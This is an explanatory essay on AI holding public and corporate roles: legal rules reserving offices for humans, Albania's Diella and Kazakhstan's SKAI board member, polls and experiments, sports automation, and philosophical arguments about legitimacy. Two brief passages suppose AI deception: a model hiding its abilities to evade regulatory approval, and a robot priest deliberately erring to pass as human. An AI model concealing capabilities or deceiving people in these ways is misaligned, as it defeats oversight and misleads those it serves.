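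In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI and asked a California judge to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the case before the judge ruled. Judges can be very good at deciding what a contract means and at making each side respond to the other's experts. But courts are slow and usually wait for someone to bring a case, which might be long after the system has been built.

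An international body could check a computing limit by inspecting data centres and counting chips. Ruling that a country's system was superintelligent would be much harder, because it would require access to that country's most secret technology. Governments might ignore even a correct finding. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

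No single body has both the knowledge and the independence to decide, so dividing the work would be sensible. Legislators could set the threshold, since deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice. A regulator with a right to inspect could measure systems against it, using outside experts, and companies could appeal to a court.

The law would also have to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear, which could matter more than who decides. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor would have to prove that a system is superintelligent, so the developer would benefit from any doubt. For new medicines, by contrast, a company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The Sanders–Casar bill would similarly require federal approval before a company deploys an advanced AI system, Cappelletti reports. A developer would then gain nothing from a model that hid its abilities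 or from an ambiguous test result, because it couldn't deploy the system until the doubt was resolved.

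## Which roles do law and public opinion reserve for people today?

Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are registered, requires every company director to be a human being, so even a system that passed every test of superintelligence could not join the board of a company registered there. Other rules keep machines out of elected office, courtrooms and the decision to use nuclear weapons. These rules come from constitutions, company law, the European Union's AI Act and its data protection law (the GDPR), guidance from China's highest court, and a commitment by two presidents.

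### What the law requires

A "natural person" in these rules is a human being, as opposed to a company or other body that the law treats as a person.

| Role or decision | Rule | Limit of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Must be a natural-born citizen, at least 35, and resident for 14 years | Does not restrict whose advice a president follows |
| Member of the UK Parliament | Must be at least 18 and a British, Irish or qualifying Commonwealth citizen | Does not restrict whose advice a member follows |
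| Director of a Delaware company | Every director must be a natural person | The board may let others run the company under its direction |
| Director of a UK company | At least one director must be a natural person | Other directors may be companies |
| Judge in the EU | Recital 61 of the AI Act leaves the final decision to people | A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not bind anyone by itself |
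| Judge in China | Guidance from 2022 forbids AI to decide in a judge's place | AI may assist the judge |
| Decision with serious effects on a person in the EU | Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by machine | Exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law |
| Use of nuclear weapons | The US and Chinese presidents affirmed in 2024 that people should keep control | No treaty and no inspections |

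Few of the people who wrote the older rules had machines in mind. The framers of the US Constitution wanted to keep young and foreign-born candidates out of the presidency, and their rules also exclude computer programs, which cannot be natural-born citizens. Delaware's rule mainly stops companies from sitting on each other's boards. These laws exclude AI, but they are weak evidence that anyone considered giving it these jobs and decided against it.

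The rules for judges are better evidence because they were written with AI in mind. Recital 61 of the EU AI Act accepts that AI can support judges, but says that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The binding part of the Act only classes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law as "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight but not a ban. Guidance issued by China's Supreme People's Court in December 2022 is stricter. It forbids AI to replace a judge's decision, however far the technology advances, and leaves responsibility for the ruling with the judge. Read literally, it would bar even a superintelligence that judged better than any human from deciding cases.

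Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their commitment covers that decision but not the warning systems that would inform it, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping its word.

Company law leaves more room for AI systems than the rules on directors suggest. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so a board of people could leave most of the running of the company to an AI system, provided that they directed it. In Britain, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, any legal person can be a director as long as at least one director is human. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a director. Another company could serve alongside the human director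 and follow an AI system's recommendation on every vote, but that company would need a human director of its own. Parliament passed a near-total ban on companies serving as directors in 2015, but the law firm Burness Paull notes that it has not taken effect.

Article 22 of the GDPR affects far more people than the rules about high office, because it covers decisions such as refusing someone a loan. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, or that the customer has explicitly agreed to, but the customer can then insist on human intervention. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its version in 2025. Companies there may now automate most such decisions if people can contest them and ask for a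 human review. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

A German case tested what "solely" means. SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave a woman a low score, and her bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If SCHUFA had won, the woman might have had no useful claim against anyone, because the agency would not have counted as making a decision and the bank could have said that an employee formally made it.

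### Albania's AI minister

Albania seems to have broken the pattern by making a chatbot a minister. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, which had been helping people use the government's website since January, would join his cabinet and make public tenders (competitions for government contracts) "100% incorruptible". Albania has a long history of corruption in awarding these contracts.

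Diella never legally became a minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The president's decree therefore gave Rama responsibility for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. The Albanian Government's cabinet list names Rama and 16 ministers, who swore an oath on the constitution, and mentions Diella only in Rama's entry. Newsday (2025) reported that President Bajram Begaj stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post when journalists asked him whether the arrangement broke the constitution.

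Rama played a video of Diella's avatar to parliament that month. The script included the line "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function", which is close to the instrumentalist view that results alone can justify a way of ruling. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the session after 25 minutes.

Diella functions as a website assistant. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Rama's plan for it to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders had not yet been carried out, and the government had not fully explained how it would work. In November Rama announced that people could speak to Diella to get help finding services and filling in forms, and that 19 services had become easier to use (Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi*, "Diella helps you step by step"). The same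 month the government used the avatar in a video to present a new system of centralised purchasing, which a press officer could also have done (24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*, "Less bureaucracy").

A lawsuit shows who is responsible for Diella. Anila Bisha, an actor, alleges that the government used her face and voice for the avatar without permission. The government denies this. She is seeking €1 million from the cabinet, the state agency that built Diella, a private company and Rama, DW reports. Diella, which has no legal personhood or money, is not a defendant.

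Prosecutors accuse the agency's senior officials of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. By August they had charged the director and deputy director, though nobody had been indicted. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, but the case weakens Rama's argument for the chatbot. Although a chatbot can't take bribes, a corrupt official who controlled its instructions could make it favour a chosen bidder.

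### Kazakhstan's AI director

Kazakhstan went further by giving an AI system a seat and a vote on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that owns much of the country's oil, uranium, railway and telecommunications business. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected the system, called SKAI, on September 26, 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights and explains that it analyses the fund's regulations and every board decision since 2008.

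By the end of the year SKAI had taken part in six of the seven board meetings held since its election, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. Its attendance doesn't show how much it influenced the board's decisions. The board has seven human members, and if all of them vote, SKAI can change the result only when they split four to three, by turning the majority into a tie. If one of them were absent and the other six split evenly, SKAI could decide the matter.

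It is doubtful that Kazakh law allows the fund Samruk-Kazyna to have an AI on its board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quotes the country's law on joint-stock companies, which says that "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". The fund replied to a shareholders' association that a special law lets the government elect its directors. It does, but Ospanov points out that the special law covers who chooses directors and does not change who is eligible. By the fund's reasoning, the government could also elect another company to the board, which Kazakh company law does not otherwise allow.

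Voting causes a more practical difficulty. In 2025 the board held 16 of its 21 meetings by absentee ballot. Someone has to give SKAI the papers and may have to sign a ballot for it, and Ospanov warns that a court might treat this as delegation, which the law forbids. Because the board approves share sales, large debts and acquisitions, he advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case someone overturns a decision on the grounds that SKAI took part.

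It is also unclear what SKAI is independent of. Independent directors are supposed to be able to challenge a company's managers and owners, but SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's own companies. The fund may have reconsidered calling SKAI independent, because Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all human, and SKAI as an ordinary member.

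SKAI has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable for anything. Only the human directors, led by the prime minister, and the government that appointed them could be. If a disastrous investment passed because of SKAI's vote, the directors who had voted against the investment could reasonably object to being blamed.

The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna* reports that on November 11, 2026, officers detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, during a corruption investigation into the fund. Zhakupov had sat on the board with SKAI and called its introduction "a quantum leap". Nobody has shown that the suspected offence involved a board decision, so the arrest is not much evidence about SKAI. The government has since replaced Zhakupov with Zhenis Kassymbek (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*) and is overhauling the fund (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan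 Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). The fund still listed SKAI as a director in August, but SKAI might lose its seat in the overhaul.

### AI candidates in Cheyenne and Brighton

Voters have had at least two chances to elect someone who promised to let AI make the decisions. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and pledged to follow VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's technology. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter can run for office, and an AI system cannot vote. Local officials let Miller run because he was a qualified voter. He won 327 votes in the August primary, about 3% of the total.

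Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for the British Parliament in Brighton Pavilion that July as "AI Steve". Residents could discuss policy with an AI version of him at any hour. A panel of local people would approve or reject the ideas from those conversations, and Endacott would vote accordingly in Parliament. He came last with 179 votes, about 0.3%.

Both campaigns were legal because a person's name was on the ballot. If either candidate had won, he would have held the office and answered for what he did in it. No court would have made him keep his promise to obey the software, so voters would have had to trust Miller to keep his.

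During the campaign, OpenAI also took action against VIC for breaking its rules on political use. A city that elected a mayor to follow a commercial chatbot would depend on a company that could change or withdraw the chatbot without asking the voters.

The election results are poor evidence of what people think of AI in government. Miller and Endacott were little-known outsiders, and such candidates usually lose badly. To find out how many votes they lost by using AI, someone would need to know how they would have done without it.

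### What people tell pollsters

Polls reach more people, but the answers depend heavily on the question. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults on whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About three-quarters accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather. About six in ten wanted AI to have no role in deciding how to govern the country, and 73% wanted it to have none in advising people about their faith in God.

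Taken literally, "no role at all" would rule out even a health minister using AI to predict how many hospital beds a city will need. Many respondents were probably picturing AI in charge, and might have answered differently if Pew had asked about AI as an adviser.

In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they felt about giving some national parliamentarians' seats to an AI with access to their data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of British respondents and 60% of Americans were opposed.

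The question combines two proposals, cutting the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI, and the first appeals to people who dislike politicians. If 35% of people liked the idea of an AI legislator, and another 16% didn't but would accept almost anything that removed some members of parliament, the survey would show 51% support for algorithms in parliament. Asking a second group about the same cut in seats, with no AI to fill them, would have shown how much of the support was for the AI. The samples were also small, averaging about 250 people per country, so each national figure has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The survey came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when few respondents had ever talked to a capable AI system.

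Neither survey shows whether opponents would change their minds if the machine became better at the job. Friis and Riley (2025) tested this in *Performance or Principle* by asking 2,357 American adults to rate ten occupations each, out of 940. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it was at the time. The figure rose to 58% when Friis and Riley described an AI system that outperformed humans at lower cost.

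The difference between those figures represents objections about performance, which fade as machines improve, but objections of principle remain. People regarded automation as morally repugnant in about 12% of occupations (roughly 110), including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership. That leaves about 30% of occupations, which people neither wanted to automate nor considered off limits. Some of these respondents may not have believed in the superior machine they were asked to imagine, and real experience of one could still persuade them.

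These results are for whole occupations, so they don't show how people would divide up the work within one. Someone might be glad to have AI draft legislation but still be appalled by an AI legislator. The results also reflect first reactions. People who have never used an AI therapist may find the idea repugnant or appealing now and change their minds after trying one.

### What changes people's reactions?

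Experimenters can learn more by describing the same decision to everyone and changing only who makes it. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, did this in nine studies of medicine, law, driving and the military. People preferred a human decision-maker even when the machine's decision turned out well. This aversion seemed to come from a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. The aversion shrank when the machine only advised a person, or when Bigman and Gray described the machine as more expert or more capable of feeling.

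If that explanation is right, better decisions alone won't remove the objection, because people may still not believe that the machine feels anything. But beliefs about machines may have changed since 2018. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion, Gray and colleagues compared moral advice from GPT-4o with answers by the philosopher who writes the New York Times's ethics column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. This is consistent with the earlier studies, in which people were already more comfortable with machines as advisers, but it suggests that they no longer doubt that a machine can give sensible moral advice.

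*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people considered a case fairer when a human judge decided it than when an AI judge did. The gap narrowed if the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could understand. An AI judge that did both seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

That comparison favours the AI judge, because human judges can hold hearings and explain themselves too. It is still useful to a small-claims court that decides thousands of disputes on paper with hardly any explanation. People there might prefer an AI judge that listened to them over a human judge who didn't.

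Surprisingly, people preferred human judges more for their expected accuracy and thoroughness than for their ability to understand people or give them a real chance to be heard. Examiners can test accuracy, so a good record could in theory remove much of this objection to AI judges. Law professors already prefer AI answers to their colleagues' when they don't know which is which, but Posner and Saran's appeal cases show how hard it is to agree on what an accurate judgment is.

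Political decisions may be different. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Starke and Lünich had 572 people assess decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. They measured three kinds of perceived legitimacy: *input* (whether citizens can take part), *throughput* (whether the process is fair and open), and *output* (whether the results are good).

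People tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. Politicians working with AI did as well as politicians alone on process and results, but worse on citizens' chances to take part. Better software would not obviously improve participation, because a system could produce an excellent budget without giving anyone a say in it.

| Study | What reduced the objection | What did not remove it |
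|---|---|---|
| Friis and Riley | Better performance at lower cost | Moral repugnance in about 12% of occupations |
| Bigman and Gray | An advisory role, or signs of expertise and feeling | A good outcome |
| Chen and colleagues | A hearing and clear reasons | Equal procedures for both kinds of judge |
| Starke and Lünich | Sharing the decision with politicians | A lack of citizen participation |

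All four studies describe imaginary situations to people with nothing at stake. A defendant facing prison might care much more than these participants about who the judge is, or might care only about going free. At most, the studies measure perceived legitimacy.

### Why athletes accept machine rulings

Professional athletes already live with machine rulings and lose money because of them. In tennis, cameras track the ball and a computer works out where it landed. From 2006, players at big tournaments could use this system to challenge a limited number of human line calls. Tournaments then began using it for every line call. The men's tour adopted it everywhere in 2025, and Wimbledon stopped using line judges the same year, after 147 years. Players can no longer challenge a line call, because the machine's ruling is the official one.

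Major League Baseball has only partly automated the calling of balls and strikes. A pitch that the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an imaginary box, and otherwise it is a ball. The umpire behind the plate still calls every pitch, but since the 2026 season each team has started with two challenges, which are decided by a computer. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and they must do so immediately and without help from the bench. The computer's ruling appears on the stadium screen within seconds, and a team that was right keeps its challenge.

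Baseball had also tried full automation in its minor leagues, with a computer calling every pitch and the umpire announcing the result. Players and fans preferred letting players challenge the umpire's calls, even though full automation would correct more mistakes, so they evidently cared about something besides accuracy. Catchers in particular had spent years learning to catch borderline pitches so that they looked like strikes, and full automation would have made that skill worthless. In the 2025 spring training trial, players won about 52% of their challenges. In the league's own survey, 72% of fans said the challenge system had improved the experience and 10% said it had made it worse.

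Several features of these systems made them easy to accept. Whether a ball touched a line is a question of fact, and before a point begins, both players have the same interest in a correct answer. Spectators see a replay within seconds. Tennis players had also used the machine to correct officials for well over a decade before it replaced those officials, so they had plenty of evidence that it was usually right. In both sports, a human umpire still controls the match and can discipline players or stop play.

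The league had to agree on a definition of the strike zone before a computer could apply one. The rule book defined the zone by the batter's body, but umpires called a rounder one. The league settled on a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%. People had to decide this because it affects how baseball is played: a taller zone favours pitchers over batters. The computer only measures whether a pitch meets the definition.

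Acceptance weakens when people can see evidence that the machine is wrong, or when its operators make mistakes. On clay courts the ball leaves a mark. At the Madrid Open in 2025, Alexander Zverev was so sure a call was wrong that he photographed the mark with his phone, and the umpire gave him a warning. The French Open, also on clay, kept its line judges that year. At Wimbledon an operator accidentally switched off part of the system during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. Kartal hit a shot out, which should have given Pavlyuchenkova the point, but the system made no call and the umpire ordered the players to replay it. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game and complained that it had been stolen from her, though she won the match. The organisers apologised and changed the system so that operators could no longer switch it off by hand.

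John Roberts told senators in 2005, before he became Chief Justice of the United States, that a judge's job is "to call balls and strikes". A few legal questions are like that, such as whether a driver was speeding or a company filed its appeal on time, and many countries already use cameras to detect speeding. Most hard legal questions are less clear-cut, as in the car accident case that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-5, where South Dakota's judges had to find the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Before that ruling could be automated the way baseball automated the strike zone, lawyers would have to agree on how to measure such a relationship.

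## Why might a role need a human holder even if a machine does it better?

A tennis player who loses a point to a machine's correct call has little to complain about, but a prisoner whom a machine has correctly sentenced to ten years might still object that no machine should have that power over him. Whether he is right depends on why anyone would want a human judge.

### Performance, taste and legitimacy

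The simplest reason to keep a person in a job is that people still do it better. That is a good reason to have human café managers in 2026, but it would disappear if machines overtook them. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) accept that humans might be innately superior at certain things, as some people believe, but they point out that no law of physics or economics stops machines from surpassing human intelligence and dexterity. A machine could replace a worker without having a soul or consciousness, as long as it did the tasks well, including those that call for tact.

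Customers may also simply like dealing with people. Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people would rather have a human do even if a machine does it better and more cheaply. Possible examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They think these jobs will survive only if customers can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans after seeing that machines have a better record, and have enough income to pay for human service. Telling them apart might be hard if, for example, a robot priest made a few deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

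A preference for human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate, according to Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people who now prefer human decisions from their government may one day demand decisions by AI instead.

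Priests fit Korinek and Juelfs's description well, but judges and lawmakers don't. A parishioner who prefers a human priest can have one even if her neighbour chooses a machine. Citizens can't each choose their own parliament, and defendants can't choose between a human judge and a machine. Judges and lawmakers make decisions that bind people who never chose them and may hate the result, so they need legitimacy as well as demand for their services.

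If a robot priest passed as human for 20 years, his parishioners might feel cheated when they found out, but they would have had the comfort they came for. If a judge turned out to be a machine, like the Chief Justice that Kerr and Mathen imagined, lawyers would immediately start appealing its rulings.

Suppose a machine is better at judging than anyone alive and everybody has come to like it. People could still ask whether it has a right to decide, even though they could no longer defend human judges on grounds of performance or taste.

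### Being accepted and having the right

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, thinks that a decision's legitimacy depends on both its results and how people reach it, because either standard has odd consequences by itself. Someone who looked only at results might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts, while someone who looked only at the process might have to approve of a respectful one that clearly led to a bad decision.

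On any of these views, public acceptance is not enough. Suppose a stranger uses a forged letter from the treasury to collect taxes in a remote valley for ten years, and keeps the money. Even if 90% of the villagers said in a survey that he was entitled to collect it, they would be wrong. The genuine collector has that right, even if the villagers chase him away.

Acceptance still matters in practice, because a government that nobody obeys can't do much. It can also create a right to govern if people express it through a procedure that can grant that right. An AI doesn't become mayor because 60% of people favour it in a poll. If the same 60% voted for it in an election, under a law that allowed it to stand, they would have a much better claim to have given it the office.

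There are at least five arguments that some offices need human holders even if a machine would perform better. They all have weaknesses, and they apply to different offices.

### Acting in someone's name

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between standing for people and acting for them. A flag can stand for a country. A legislator has to act for constituents, which means using independent judgment in their interests while remaining responsive to their wishes. Pitkin was not writing about AI, but her distinction suggests an argument against AI legislators:

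1. Laws bind citizens partly because their representatives made them in the citizens' name.
2. To act in their name, a representative needs their authorisation and must be able to take on a duty to them.
3. A machine can't take on a duty. At most, it can stand for citizens, as an opinion poll does.
4. Therefore a machine can't be a legislator.

Pitkin distinguishes between resembling the public and acting on its behalf. A system trained on millions of citizens' opinions might resemble the public more closely than a parliament full of lawyers does, but that wouldn't by itself enable it to negotiate a budget on anyone's behalf.

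The obvious objection is that authorisation comes from the voters, whatever the candidate is made of. Suppose a country amends its constitution to let machines stand for office, and its voters then elect one by a large majority. It is hard to see what authorisation the machine would lack. Non-human bodies already act for people, as when a bank is the executor of a will.

But a bank acts through employees and directors who can understand their duties, and a court can hold them to those duties. Voters might also be unsure what they had authorised, because an AI legislator that its developer updated in March would no longer be quite the one they elected in January. The country could forbid updates, although human legislators change their minds too.

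The argument is therefore strong against a machine that takes office because experts consider it the best candidate, since nobody has asked the people it will govern. It is much weaker against a machine those people have elected.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Accountability seems to give a more direct reason to exclude machines:

1. People should hold power over others only if those others can call them to account for misusing it.
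2. Calling people to account means demanding an explanation and, if it isn't good enough, imposing something they would mind, such as dismissal, prison or disgrace.
3. A machine has no career, liberty or reputation that it would mind losing, so nobody can punish or shame it.
4. Therefore a machine should not hold power over people.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends something close to the first premise. According to Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* (2022), he thinks officials may use their own discretion only under certain conditions, one of which is that people can contest the officials' decisions and punish any abuse.

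Someone might object that punishment is mainly a remedy for human weakness. Judges face prison for taking bribes because the threat deters some of them. A machine has no use for a bribe, and engineers can try to correct its faults directly, so it could be safe without being punishable, as a bridge is.

A role might also need a human holder because of what people owe to the victims of a mistake. A man who has spent eight years in prison for someone else's crime deserves an answer from somebody who accepts responsibility for what happened to him, as well as an assurance that engineers have fixed the software.

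Accountability requires someone to answer for each decision, but that person need not have made it. In 1982 Lord Carrington resigned as Britain's foreign secretary after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, taking responsibility for his department's failure to foresee the invasion. A minister could answer for a machine in the same way, as long as the minister had enough control over it for the blame to be fair.

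### Equal standing among citizens

The philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts from the fact that people disagree about justice. Everyone's judgment is fallible and tends to favour the interests they understand best, which are usually their own. If one group imposed its judgment on everyone else, it would be treating the others as less important, so Christiano argues that citizens should have an equal say. Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), is more concerned with hierarchy. People have a complaint against being placed beneath another person, and equal influence over political decisions helps to prevent this. An argument against machine rulers might go like this:

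1. Citizens are equals, so none of them is entitled to rule the others as a superior.
2. A government respects this equality only if citizens have an equal say in who governs them.
3. If a machine governs simply because it is better at governing, citizens don't have that say.
4. Therefore a machine should not govern on those grounds.

Sparks and Jayaram think equality can count in favour of machines. They draw on Pettit's idea of domination, which means living at the mercy of someone else's will. A slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never interferes, because the master could. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has a little of the same power. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system has no will, so it can't dominate anyone, and nobody has to flatter it to get fair treatment. Kolodny's complaint seems to disappear too, since people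 ruled by a machine are not beneath another person.

However, there may be people behind the machine. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a bank whose lending algorithm serves the bankers' interests and whose customers can't contest its decisions. Sparks and Jayaram would want elected representatives to adopt any system used in government, citizens to be able to challenge its decisions, and its designers to include only factors that everyone could accept.

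Even a perfectly impartial machine could preserve inequality. Sparks and Jayaram discuss an example from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, in which a mugger waits in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower anyone, but the authorities would punish him effectively only if he attacked a man. A machine that enforced this society's laws impartially would leave women no better protected.

Sparks and Jayaram discuss machines that replace officials' discretion in applying the law. But a head of government has to choose goals and respond to events that no rule foresaw, so a machine in that office would need a great deal of discretion. Citizens would depend on its choices whether or not philosophers agreed that it had a will.

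The objection is also weaker against Christiano's view than against Kolodny's. If a machine made every decision, citizens would be equal only in having no say, and everyone's judgment would be treated as equally worthless.

Equal standing may not require elected politicians, either. In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2024) doubts that Kolodny's defence of representative democracy is decisive and suggests that egalitarians should be open to other ways of limiting hierarchy. For example, a country might choose citizens by lot to set a machine's goals.

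### Reasons people can follow

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part in decisions. His argument, which he models on David Estlund's work on rule by experts, has two premises:

1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits their ability to do either.
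3. Therefore this reliance is a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. Very different products end up side by side, so workers need the algorithm to find anything. They know what the system is for, and it works very well, but nobody could follow its workings in detail. Danaher fears that public decisions will become just as hard to follow.

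Suppose a tax agency uses an algorithm to choose whom to investigate. Danaher thinks it wouldn't be enough to tell taxpayers that the algorithm looks for likely evaders, because respecting people as moral equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors behind the choice. They don't need to understand every detail of the software.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern owe explanations to the whole political community. Under what he calls the publicity requirement, reasonably competent members must be able to work out whether their rulers govern legitimately and with proper authority.

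One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that helps American courts decide whom to detain before trial. Its maker keeps its workings secret. The company's chief executive could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. A defendant who received a full explanation of his own score still might not discover the change, because it shows up only across thousands of cases.

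But human decisions can be hard to follow too. Huq points out that a criminal court may confuse a defendant without legal training as much as any algorithm would. The federal judges in Posner and Saran's war crimes case seemed to favour the sympathetic defendant, yet none of them mentioned sympathy. A superintelligence might explain its decisions more clearly than any judge has.

Even if a judge's written reasons don't reveal what went on in the judge's head, an appeal court can read them, find a mistake in the argument and reverse the decision. If people could check a machine's reasons in the same way, the machine would meet Danaher's and Lazar's requirement, while a human judge who gave no reasons would not. The requirement would restrict a superintelligence most where its advantage was greatest, because the superintelligence might be right for reasons that no person could follow.

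*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* raises a further objection to Danaher, which is that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. On this view, an opaque system that caused no such violations might be legitimate. But citizens would need a way to check that it had caused none, and Lazar's publicity requirement is meant to give them one.

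### Judges who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a reason for human judges that has nothing to do with the quality of their decisions:

1. In a democracy, people who pass judgment should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. A human judge or juror could one day be the defendant, but a machine could not.
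3. Therefore machines should not pass judgment on people.

They think this exposure gives judgment a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could all be tried themselves some day. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots also stand trial.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that role reversal encourages mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate. They intend their argument to hold even if machines become "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense".

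Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, human judges who could never face trial themselves might become careless about convicting people, but a machine might be careful even though it couldn't either. Role reversal is also fairly theoretical for many human judges. A wealthy judge of 60 is unlikely to stand trial for robbing a corner shop.

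Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that self-rule is one of the purposes of courts, and that a machine can't provide it, however careful it is. When citizens judge each other, they apply rules that they also live under. This probably won't convince someone who thinks courts exist only to reach correct verdicts.

Mercy is a harder case. A system could be programmed to reduce sentences for parents of sick children. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could say that this is just another rule, whereas mercy means choosing to be more lenient than the rules require. But the parent gets the same shorter sentence either way. Judges who have the discretion to be merciful can also use it to favour defendants they like.

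### Is there a right to a human decision?

If these arguments applied to every official decision, people would have a general right to a human decision, as Article 22 of the GDPR seems to assume. Huq considers whether accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the reasoning or the wider effects on society could justify such a right, and concludes that none of them does.

Machines are often more accurate than people. One study that Huq cites looked at hearings for people accused of domestic violence. It estimated that using a machine's predictions to decide whom to release could cut the proportion who reoffended from 20% to 10%.

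A human decision doesn't always treat people with more dignity, either. An official who hurriedly ranks a queue of welfare claimants may humiliate them, and some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

Huq takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. This is a good argument for checking the machine's results, but it doesn't show that a person should have made the decision, since officials wrongly refuse people too. Huq tentatively proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which would at least require sound training data and performance that meets the industry's usual standards.

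Adam-Prassl (2026) is similarly critical of Article 22 in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He concludes that the right has failed in all its purposes, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity, and that the law needs other ways to give people control over their lives.

Someone who wants human legislators can accept most of this. Huq mainly discusses decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on bail and welfare. He excludes decisions with a moral element, at least "until it is possible to settle morals by machine". He doesn't find the claim that a state's legitimacy depends on citizens' personal participation compelling, but he admits that he can't fully answer it.

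A superintelligence might remove Huq's technical exception, because it would probably be far better than people at moral reasoning too. Anyone who still wanted to exclude it from high office would then have to rely on arguments about legitimacy.

### Five roles

The table shows how strongly each argument supports having a human in each of five roles.

| Role | Acting in people's name | Someone to answer | Equal standing | Reasons people can follow | Role reversal |
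|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Head of government | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Judge | Weak | Moderate | Points both ways | Strong | Strong |
| Chief executive | None | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Tax assessor | None | Weak | Favours the machine | Moderate | None |

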